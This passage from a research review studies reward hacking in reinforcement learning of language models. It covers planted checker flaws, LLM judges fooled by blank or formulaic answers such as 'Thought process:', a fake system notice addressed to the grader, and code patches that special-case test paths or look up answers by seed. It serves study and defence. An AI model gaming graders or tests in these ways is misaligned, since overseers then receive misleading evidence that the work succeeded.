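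Other studies found similar results. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B still achieved reasonable results in mathematics when trained with random rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B did not improve. Both models improved on two sets of logic tasks that already suited them, but not on harder ones. Memorised benchmark problems may also explain the gains in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from memory when given the first 60% of each. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained this model on newly generated arithmetic, correct rewards produced clear gains, but random or incorrect ones produced small and unstable gains at most. The concern extends well beyond these papers, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

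Rewarding phrases also lowered accuracy later in training, because the model kept returning to its earlier reasoning and repeating it from new angles. It often reached the right result but ran out of space before stating it. A penalty for repeated text did not prevent this, since the wording kept changing. The model could earn the reward on every question with this habit, so training kept reinforcing it after it had stopped helping.

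### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied such habits under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly, so the experimenters knew the true reward at every step and could introduce any error they chose.

The experimenters used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, neither of which had yet been tuned to follow instructions. Each of the 500 steps used 64 new problems with four answers each. No problem appeared twice, so the models could not memorise errors on particular problems. The difficulty was set so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect checker.

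Some of the planted errors were random flips, and others depended on the answer's content. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and another accepted any answer containing "Certainly". Two more accepted wrong results that were close to the true value, one within 10% and the other within 100%. Another checker rejected correct answers that contained a common mark for setting off a formula. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on 500 new problems.

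| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, 50% false positives | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, 50% false negatives | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts results within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

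Egashira and colleagues call the main patterns delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, true reward rises more slowly than with a perfect checker but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it levels off well below that, and in a collapse it falls. Random errors and the rejected formula mark caused delays, although OLMo had not caught up by step 500 when the checker rejected half its right answers. The results held across three repeated runs, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same patterns.

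The "python" result contradicts the rule that a positive J leads to learning. This checker never rejected a right answer, so its false negative rate was zero and J could not be negative. J started close to 1 because few wrong answers contained the word. The theory behind the rule assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. Here, wrong answers containing the word always passed and the rest always failed, so training could shift the policy towards the ones that passed. As it did, the false positive rate rose and J fell towards zero, which its high initial value did not indicate.

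Plateaus have a simpler cause. The checker that tolerated approximate results had a false positive rate close to 100% by about step 50. Nearly every group then consisted of four accepted answers, so learning stopped. These policies could still do sums. With 16 attempts at each problem, the Qwen model trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training. The model trained on "python", however, solved only 4.0%.

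### Conditional advantage and the habits that come with a word

The Qwen model's method of answering depended on which word it was trained on, although a policy could in principle add "python" to a correct solution without making it wrong. After training on "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then did ordinary arithmetic. After training on "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output, since it could not run code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

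Egashira and colleagues measure this association by a pattern's conditional advantage. They score the answers with a perfect checker, calculate each answer's advantage, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the pattern. Suppose two of eight answers are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the pattern occurs in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3 = +0.96. If the pattern occurs only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

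They then rewarded about 60 three-word phrases, one per training run. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers at the start of training. Four of them show the range of outcomes.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of starting answers | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
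| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct arithmetic until almost every answer contained them, and learning then levelled off. "Reason step by" had a negative conditional advantage, but it came from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt without giving an answer. "Let me verify" had an equally negative conditional advantage but was less common at the start, and it disappeared.

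*Rate or Fate?* suggests why the starting frequency matters so much. In its theory, answers that earn the same reward still compete, and the most common one gains fastest. A wrong answer containing a rewarded phrase scores 1, the same as a right answer, so the phrase has to be common enough at the start to keep up with correct answers. In an extreme case, a Qwen model already tuned to follow instructions never wrote the rewarded phrase "python" during training, and its accuracy developed much as it did with a perfect checker.

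Some patterns are also hard to produce reliably. When the checker accepted every answer within a certain length range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The rate rose further when the range was wide or close to the length that answers reached under clean training.

### A trigger that paid only half the time

In a further test, the checker accepted "python" answers only some of the time. At an acceptance rate of 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. The Qwen model started to collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model learned to exploit the word, and training was close to normal.

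Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. But Egashira and colleagues calculate conditional advantage with a perfect checker, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty checker gives a reward. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers fits the results better. If wrong answers always pass, they get the same reward as right ones, so training doesn't push the policy back towards correct work. If they pass 80% of the time, right answers get 0.2 more on average and can become more common again as long as the policy still produces some. At 50%, the difference is 0.5. Writing code may still get more reward than attempting the sum at first, when only about 20% of attempts succeed, but not once half of them do.

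The habit could keep its advantage over honest attempts on problems where those attempts rarely succeed. Egashira and colleagues did not test this, since both their models could learn to solve most of the sums.

### Why a smaller error region did more harm

The checkers that accepted approximate results allowed errors in both directions. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted only results on one side of the true value, which halved the accepted range. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start and so had a higher J, but it led to lower true reward than the two-sided version, especially for OLMo.

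In a hypothetical example, the true result is 100 and a policy's answers scatter around some value with a standard deviation of 4.

| Accepted range | Accepted if answers centre on 100 | Accepted if answers centre on 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 99% | 89% |
| 100 to 110 | 49% | 79% |

The policy earns most by aiming at the true result when the checker uses the wider range. The narrower range rewards aiming too high, because the true result lies at its edge and half the answers around it fall outside. A policy that always calculated exactly would pass either checker, but the narrower one consistently pushes a policy that still makes mistakes away from the right answer, and the average error rate doesn't show the direction of this push.

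### When the checker wrongly rejects answers

Wrong rejections did much less harm, even when the checker rejected nearly every right answer. In the most extreme test, it rejected all answers in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than with the formula mark. Only right answers could earn reward, so the models still had to learn the task after finding a way around the checker.

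This depends on the checker accepting some right answers. If it rejected every answer in one subject, the policy would have nothing to learn from in that subject. Wrong rejections can also change which exploits a policy finds. When the experimenters combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", the Qwen model switched to Chinese and so stopped producing the word. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination.

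### How often a perfect checker had to step in

A developer may have a reliable checker that is too expensive to use throughout training. Egashira and colleagues therefore alternated a faulty checker with a perfect one. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker once every 10 steps recovered most of the lost performance, though training took longer. For "python", training still collapsed at that frequency, only a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse required the perfect checker on every second step.

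In most cases the policy kept the rewarded word or habit and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so from then on the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect checker. Occasional reliable checks can therefore restore accuracy while the faulty checker's false positive rate stays close to 100%. To find out whether the reliable checks are working, a developer has to measure the true reward directly.

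## Language-model judges: which flaw a policy exploits first, and on which problems

Egashira and colleagues planted the errors in their checkers, so they knew in advance which words a policy could exploit. Language-model judges have flaws that nobody planted, often several. A developer who finds ten such flaws before training needs to know which one the policy is likely to exploit first.

A judge here is a language model that checks whether the policy's answer agrees with a reference answer, often with the question also provided. Developers use judges partly because fixed rules reject too many right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested popular rule-based checkers for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected about 14% of right answers on average.

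### Judges that accept an empty answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten worthless answers, including a blank space and a single colon, on five sets of questions.

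| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one answer on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better or worse. A more lasting finding is that ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the flaw. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The rate of false acceptances also depended on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank answer on 57.7% of competition mathematics problems but never on a set of general questions.

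Zhao and colleagues combined two common ways of making a judge more careful: asking it to reason before deciding and taking the majority of five verdicts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked better for mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

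### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on labelled verdicts. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it then recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against it. After about 450 steps the proxy reward jumped, and the true reward, which they estimated with GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

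The same starting policy did not exploit the original judge, even though that judge accepted 23.6% of answers made up of empty symbols, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. But the same policy exploited the fine-tuned judge, so weakness alone doesn't explain the difference.

A judge's accuracy is still a rough guide to whether the policy will improve. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

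### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that a policy's own habits matter as much as the judge's flaws. Training can reinforce a worthless pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it can expect in each training step:

*exposure = responses per step × propensity × acceptance rate*

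A pattern's propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of it. In one run, 2.13% of these responses gave no answer but claimed that "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct. The judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.33.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns, 13 from the tests by Huang and colleagues and one, "Thought process:", from Zhao and colleagues. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted the patterns on 471 problems. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced a pattern by itself in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so total exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every pattern.

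They therefore seeded the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three starting policies. This varied each pattern's propensity between starting policies without changing any judge's acceptance rate.

The problems were split into a hard pool, where the original policy had solved each problem once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy pool, where it had solved each five to seven times. Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, the two pools and the three starting policies. Another nine used the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls without seeding. Each run lasted 300 steps, and the reward came only from the judge. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong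 answers that showed it and passed the judge had risen, as a share of all test answers, by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a flaw, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five it had neither. The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they are not fully independent.

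Acceptance rates alone still helped separate dangerous patterns from harmless ones. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern ranked above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time by exposure and 93.7% by acceptance rate. Exposure did better mainly at choosing among patterns that the judge often accepted.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Above that level, the step at which exploitation began was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and step 70 for an exposure of 4. One would expect this if a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold.

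Lyu and colleagues included both judges from the puzzling comparison by Huang and colleagues. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original judge on only 13%, but their similar averages across empty symbols hid this difference. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge from all three starting policies, but exploited the original judge only from the starting policy that gave a pattern an exposure above 1.92.

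### Predictions recorded before training

A formula that fits finished runs may fail on new ones, so Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten new runs. In six of these, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one run for each pair, all on hard problems.

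| Judge | Seeded pattern | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim about "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
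| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice telling the grader to accept | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. Predictions based on acceptance rates alone would have been wrong for four of the runs, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong for the other two.

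The remaining four runs repeated earlier ones with a rule blocking one pattern, to simulate a developer's patch. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four, while acceptance rates alone did so in none. Blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often changed nothing in two runs, because the policy had been exploiting a different one. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had been exploiting, it delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy exploited another.

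In the nine runs where the prediction was correct, exploitation also began within the predicted range of steps. But the ranges were wide (steps 44 to 153 in one case), and in all six two-pattern runs exploitation began earlier than the central estimate.

### Why hard problems made cheating worthwhile

All 12 runs in which the policy exploited a flaw used hard problems. Matching runs on hard and easy problems for each of the four main judges gave 12 pairs. In seven pairs the policy exploited a flaw only on the hard problems, and in the other five it exploited no flaw in either run. Some patterns on easy problems did not spread, even at exposures as high as 9.4.

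GRPO's scoring within groups suggests why. If a judge accepts a share *q* of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

*√(7(1 − q) / 8q)*

Here the standard deviation divides by seven, not by eight as in most of the earlier examples.

| Accepted answers in the group | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 (12.5%) | +2.47 | −0.35 |
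| 6 of 8 (75%) | +0.54 | −1.62 |

An accepted trick is more likely to be the only success in its group on a hard problem than on an easy one. In the first ten steps of the experiment, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted trick therefore got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Without the division by the standard deviation, which some versions of GRPO leave out, the advantage would still be about twice as large on hard problems.

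Rejected tricks matter too. If the judge accepts a pattern at rate *a*, its average advantage is approximately

*√(7/8) × (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))*

A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time has an average advantage of about +0.92 when *q* is 21%, but −0.06 when *q* is 64%. Training would therefore strongly reinforce the pattern on hard problems and slightly discourage it on easy ones. This difference arises because honest work receives much more reward on easy problems, although the judge's flaw is equally large on both.

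The same formula partly explains the one wrong prediction among the blocked runs. In that run, the fake system notice had the highest exposure, and the judge accepted it 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of all answers, so the notice had an average advantage of only about 0.09, and it never spread. The claim about "advanced algorithms" spread instead. It ranked third by exposure but had an average advantage of about 0.75. Lyu and colleagues tested a score that multiplies propensity by average advantage. This score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, though it also predicted the wrong pattern in this run.

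The pools differed both in difficulty and in their mix of problems from two sources. The gap in acceptance rates remained within a single source, but Lyu and colleagues did not train on single-source pools. Difficulty is the most likely explanation given the advantage formula, but the formula doesn't prove it.

### How a second flaw displaces the first

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", "{" began to spread at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced "{", even though its exposure at the start was only a third as high.

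At first, the judge accepted a little over a fifth of all answers. It accepted both the bracket and "Thought process:" far more often than that, and because the bracket was nearly four times as common, its rewards accumulated faster. Once brackets filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached the bracket's rate of 69%. The bracket's average advantage was then close to zero, while "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time, still had an average advantage of about 0.34.

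In all six runs where a second pattern took hold, the judge accepted it more often than the first. A developer who patches only the flaw with the highest exposure may therefore see the policy exploit a flaw with a higher acceptance rate later in training. However, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate may not replace the first if the policy has stopped producing it. In one run, the judge accepted the claim about theorems 90% of the time, but that claim disappeared from the policy's answers before training could reinforce it, and the claim about "advanced algorithms" remained.

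### Exploitation without seeding

None of the three control runs led to exploitation. Another unseeded policy, trained against the fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues, produced only five of the worthless patterns in 76,800 responses and exploited none. Seeding was therefore necessary for exploitation in this experiment, which used one small policy, integer-answer mathematics and 300 steps. In the main runs, worthless patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Larger policies may find patterns outside the 14 that the researchers could detect.

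In other experiments, policies have exploited judges without deliberate seeding. The policy of Huang and colleagues was larger and trained for longer. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of outputs became "Thought Process:" in the collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed. They also describe experiments by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, most of them to empty answers within about 170 steps. So a low natural propensity to exploit the judge can delay exploitation without preventing it.

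Similar failures occur when a judge has no reference answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight biases in judges, and policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies exploited ordinary judges of every size. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first produced answers that also received undeservedly high scores from the gold judge, so a rising gold score was no longer evidence that the policy had improved.

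### What hardening a judge achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on examples of the flaw to make it harder to exploit. They collected 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary verdicts. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted their ten worthless answers 0.1% of the time on average and matched GPT-4o's agreement with human graders. Training the same base model on the ordinary verdicts alone had already cut the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, so most of the average improvement came from those verdicts. The fragments mainly reduced the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the hardened judge.

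Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu searched a judge's own likely outputs for words that flipped its verdict, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the mean number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it on two datasets. But a new search found other words that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Whether a policy would exploit these words depends on how often it produces them, which the search doesn't measure.

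The type of judge also matters. xVerify, a model trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, and no policy exploited it in six runs. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a larger version, and the rewards that judge gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that a misleading answer is more likely to influence the verdict when the judge writes out its reasoning. But giving an immediate verdict is not enough by itself, because Qwen2.5-72B did so and still accepted most of the worthless answers. Training a judge specifically to separate right answers from wrong ones probably helps too.

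### A calibrated judge with no sign of exploitation

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward, instead of a yes or no. If a judge is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Their judge, a 27-billion-parameter model from their own company, FuturixAI, never saw the reference answers during training. They calibrated its probabilities beforehand using 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

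They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on competition mathematics and changed only the reward between runs.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary probabilities from a judge of the same size | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, whereas a policy exploiting the judge would have pushed the reward above its true accuracy.

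This is good evidence that a judge can be a useful reward, but weaker evidence that calibration prevented exploitation. The ordinary judge also improved the policy, and the 1.3-point difference between the two judges is within the noise, since each was used in only one run. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not measure how often their judge accepted blank or formulaic answers. Their policy may also have produced too few such answers to matter. At the natural rate in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, there would be about three among the 25,600 responses in one of these runs.

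The judge was less reliable on hard problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. With partial credit for correct steps, right answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, so the reward separated them much less clearly than an answer key would. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training with the key, a difference too small to be conclusive. The share of wrong answers that the judge considered correct stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy did not seem to exploit the judge's overconfidence during the 50 training steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but have not yet tested this.

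## Test suites and answer keys that are wrong on some tasks only

A gap in a test suite, such as the missing leap-year test, usually affects one task, whereas a judge that accepts a lone colon rewards the same trick on thousands of problems. A program that mishandles leap years passes the incomplete tests on every attempt, so the error does not average out as random flips do, but the same bug is not rewarded on other tasks. A wrong entry in an answer key is just as persistent, and it also causes the right answer to be marked wrong.

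### How often tests accept wrong code

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and had language models try to write patches that would pass each task's tests without fixing the bug. A task counted as hackable if such a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the project's own fix on the same inputs.

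In the current version of the audit, dated November 2026, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The first version, from June 2026, gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable had passed only with the genuine fix. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites figures from before this correction, as do Gupta and Joshi.

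The corrected rates still overstate the danger in some ways. A patch can differ from the project's fix and still be acceptable. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions. The attackers also saw the first 30 lines of the real fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

Patches in real training data are a better guide to what a policy would write. The developers of SWE-smith, a public collection of coding tasks and agent sessions, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,016 sessions whose patches had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the reference fixes, and 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case that the bug report described. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong fixes (6.4% if two reviewing models had to agree, 10.5%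 if either was enough). The sample left out patches identical to the reference fix, so the share among all rewarded patches would be slightly lower. The same procedure gave 5.4% for a second training set, R2E-Gym, and no person checked the verdicts for either set.

Some of the wrong fixes look like cheating. One patch made an exception for the exact path the test checked, and another detected the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. Other wrong fixes look like ordinary bugs, such as a registry that loaded only 400 of its 589 components.

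Models may rarely submit the wrong fixes that a test would accept. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan found 9 of 112 tasks hackable, but confirmed only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models. Both counts are lower bounds. The audit involved no training, so it doesn't show how much harm accepting wrong fixes does.

### The same tasks with leaky and stricter tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang compared training a model on a few tests per exercise with training it on many. The exercises came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+ supplied about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on 250 exercises for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward and five used only the extra tests, with the same exercises, random seeds and computing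 budget. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both groups on 292 exercises that neither had trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a separate set, HumanEval+.

Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question, the analysis and the threshold before any results existed. A loss on new exercises would count as minor if it was reliably smaller than the threshold of 1.5 percentage points.

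Policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the others, but scored only 0.20 points lower on new exercises. The 90% interval for the difference on new exercises ran from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. In the registered test, the upper bound on the shortfall was 0.75 points, half the threshold.

That bound rules out a large absolute loss, but it is less reassuring because training produced little improvement to lose. Both groups gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average gain.

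The original tests accepted wrong programs mainly on the exercises where Zhang had predicted they would. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and defined the exercise's leakiness as the share of them that failed the extra tests. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs on the 77 leaky exercises failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Across exercises, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training, and adjusting for difficulty hardly changed this. Two other small models gave similar results.

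| | Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek, 1.3B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Difference between leaky and other exercises | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Share of the suspect programs that were truly wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |

The last row is needed because some of the extra tests are also wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs in the Qwen runs that were rewarded but failed the extra tests, and found that about half were actually wrong (interval 36% to 60%). In one exercise, the program must find the longest run of capital letters, but the reference solution used to generate the expected results has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have a wrong expected result. Part of the 8.37 points therefore comes from correct programs that the stricter tests rejected.

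### Why the wrong programs did not take over

Zhang found no sign that wrong code became more common during training, even though it kept being rewarded. In the Qwen runs, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then preregistered new runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek runs were sensitive enough to detect a rise of about half a percentage point per 100 steps. The Llama runs are weaker evidence, because a rise of four percentage points over the whole run would have gone undetected about 63% of the time.

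Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach new ones. The best evidence is that, on 9 of 11 exercises with a persistent wrong output, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted but wrong programs as among those of the trained models. Training also did not make the models converge on a single program. On one exercise, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for known signs of test gaming found none.

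GRPO's formula helps to explain this, since it gives all passing programs in a group the same advantage, whether they are right or wrong. Wrong programs receive all the positive advantage only when every passing program in the group is wrong. This happened in 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one pass, and these groups were concentrated on exercises that the model could hardly solve. On exercises where the audit had found only wrong programs among those accepted, wrong programs already made up 94.6% of the rewarded programs in groups with mixed results, so their share could barely rise. On sound exercises, wrong programs received no reward.

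The share of accepted programs that are wrong can also stay flat while wrong acceptances become more common, if right acceptances grow at the same rate. In the longer Llama runs, one of two estimates showed wrong acceptances rising as a fraction of all programs, mainly early in training. Zhang also looked for harm on the 47 new MBPP exercises whose own tests were leaky. The Qwen policies trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind there, but the DeepSeek results went in the opposite direction, and this analysis was not preregistered.

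The policies could produce the errors from the start, and they could in principle tell the exercises apart because each prompt states its exercise. But a bug that earns reward on one exercise rarely earns it on the next, and genuine solutions earned reward on most exercises. The wrong acceptances therefore inflated the score without teaching the policy a behaviour it could use on other exercises.

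### How far a result from small models reaches

All three models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and the exercises need only short programs. A stronger policy might find errors that these models never produce, just as Sonnet 5.5 found far more hackable tasks than Sonnet 4. Doubling the number of steps doesn't test the effect of a stronger policy, and the longer runs reused the same 250 exercises.

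A stronger model can also recognise many of the errors. Zhang asked GPT-5.6 to judge the small models' accepted programs by reading them. Given one wrong and one right program, it rated the wrong one as more doubtful about 96% of the time. Two other large models scored only 62% and 64% on their own errors, where guessing would give 50%. A leaky suite would therefore probably still reward a strong model for some errors it doesn't recognise. These were small exploratory tests, and nobody trained the large models on the leaky reward.

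*Arctic-SWE* (2026) repeats the comparison with coding agents, using the same 4,889 tasks with either the original tests or stronger ones. Its training procedure retires tasks that the policy has mastered. By step 250, it had retired 40.9% of tasks with the original tests but 29.0% with the stronger ones, because some solutions that passed the original tests had not fixed the bug. According to Rajan, the paper also reports training gains from the stronger tests.

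Two studies of programming problems also suggest that better tests can improve the policy itself. In *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), training with better tests led to more sustained improvement on medium and hard problems, though the runs also used different software to execute the code. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports better generalisation with about 200 varied tests per problem. The small loss in Zhang's experiment may therefore be specific to easy exercises and small models.

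### Answer keys made from a model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found clear harm from equally persistent errors. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the answer keys. An earlier experiment with such keys had reported accuracy within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang rechecked its data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had marked equal expressions as different.

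They removed those keys, which left 12,769 problems, and trained with different shares of wrong keys. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong. The decline was steady, with no threshold below which wrong keys did no harm. Training on wrong keys alone was no better than rewarding the policy only for putting its answer in the required format.

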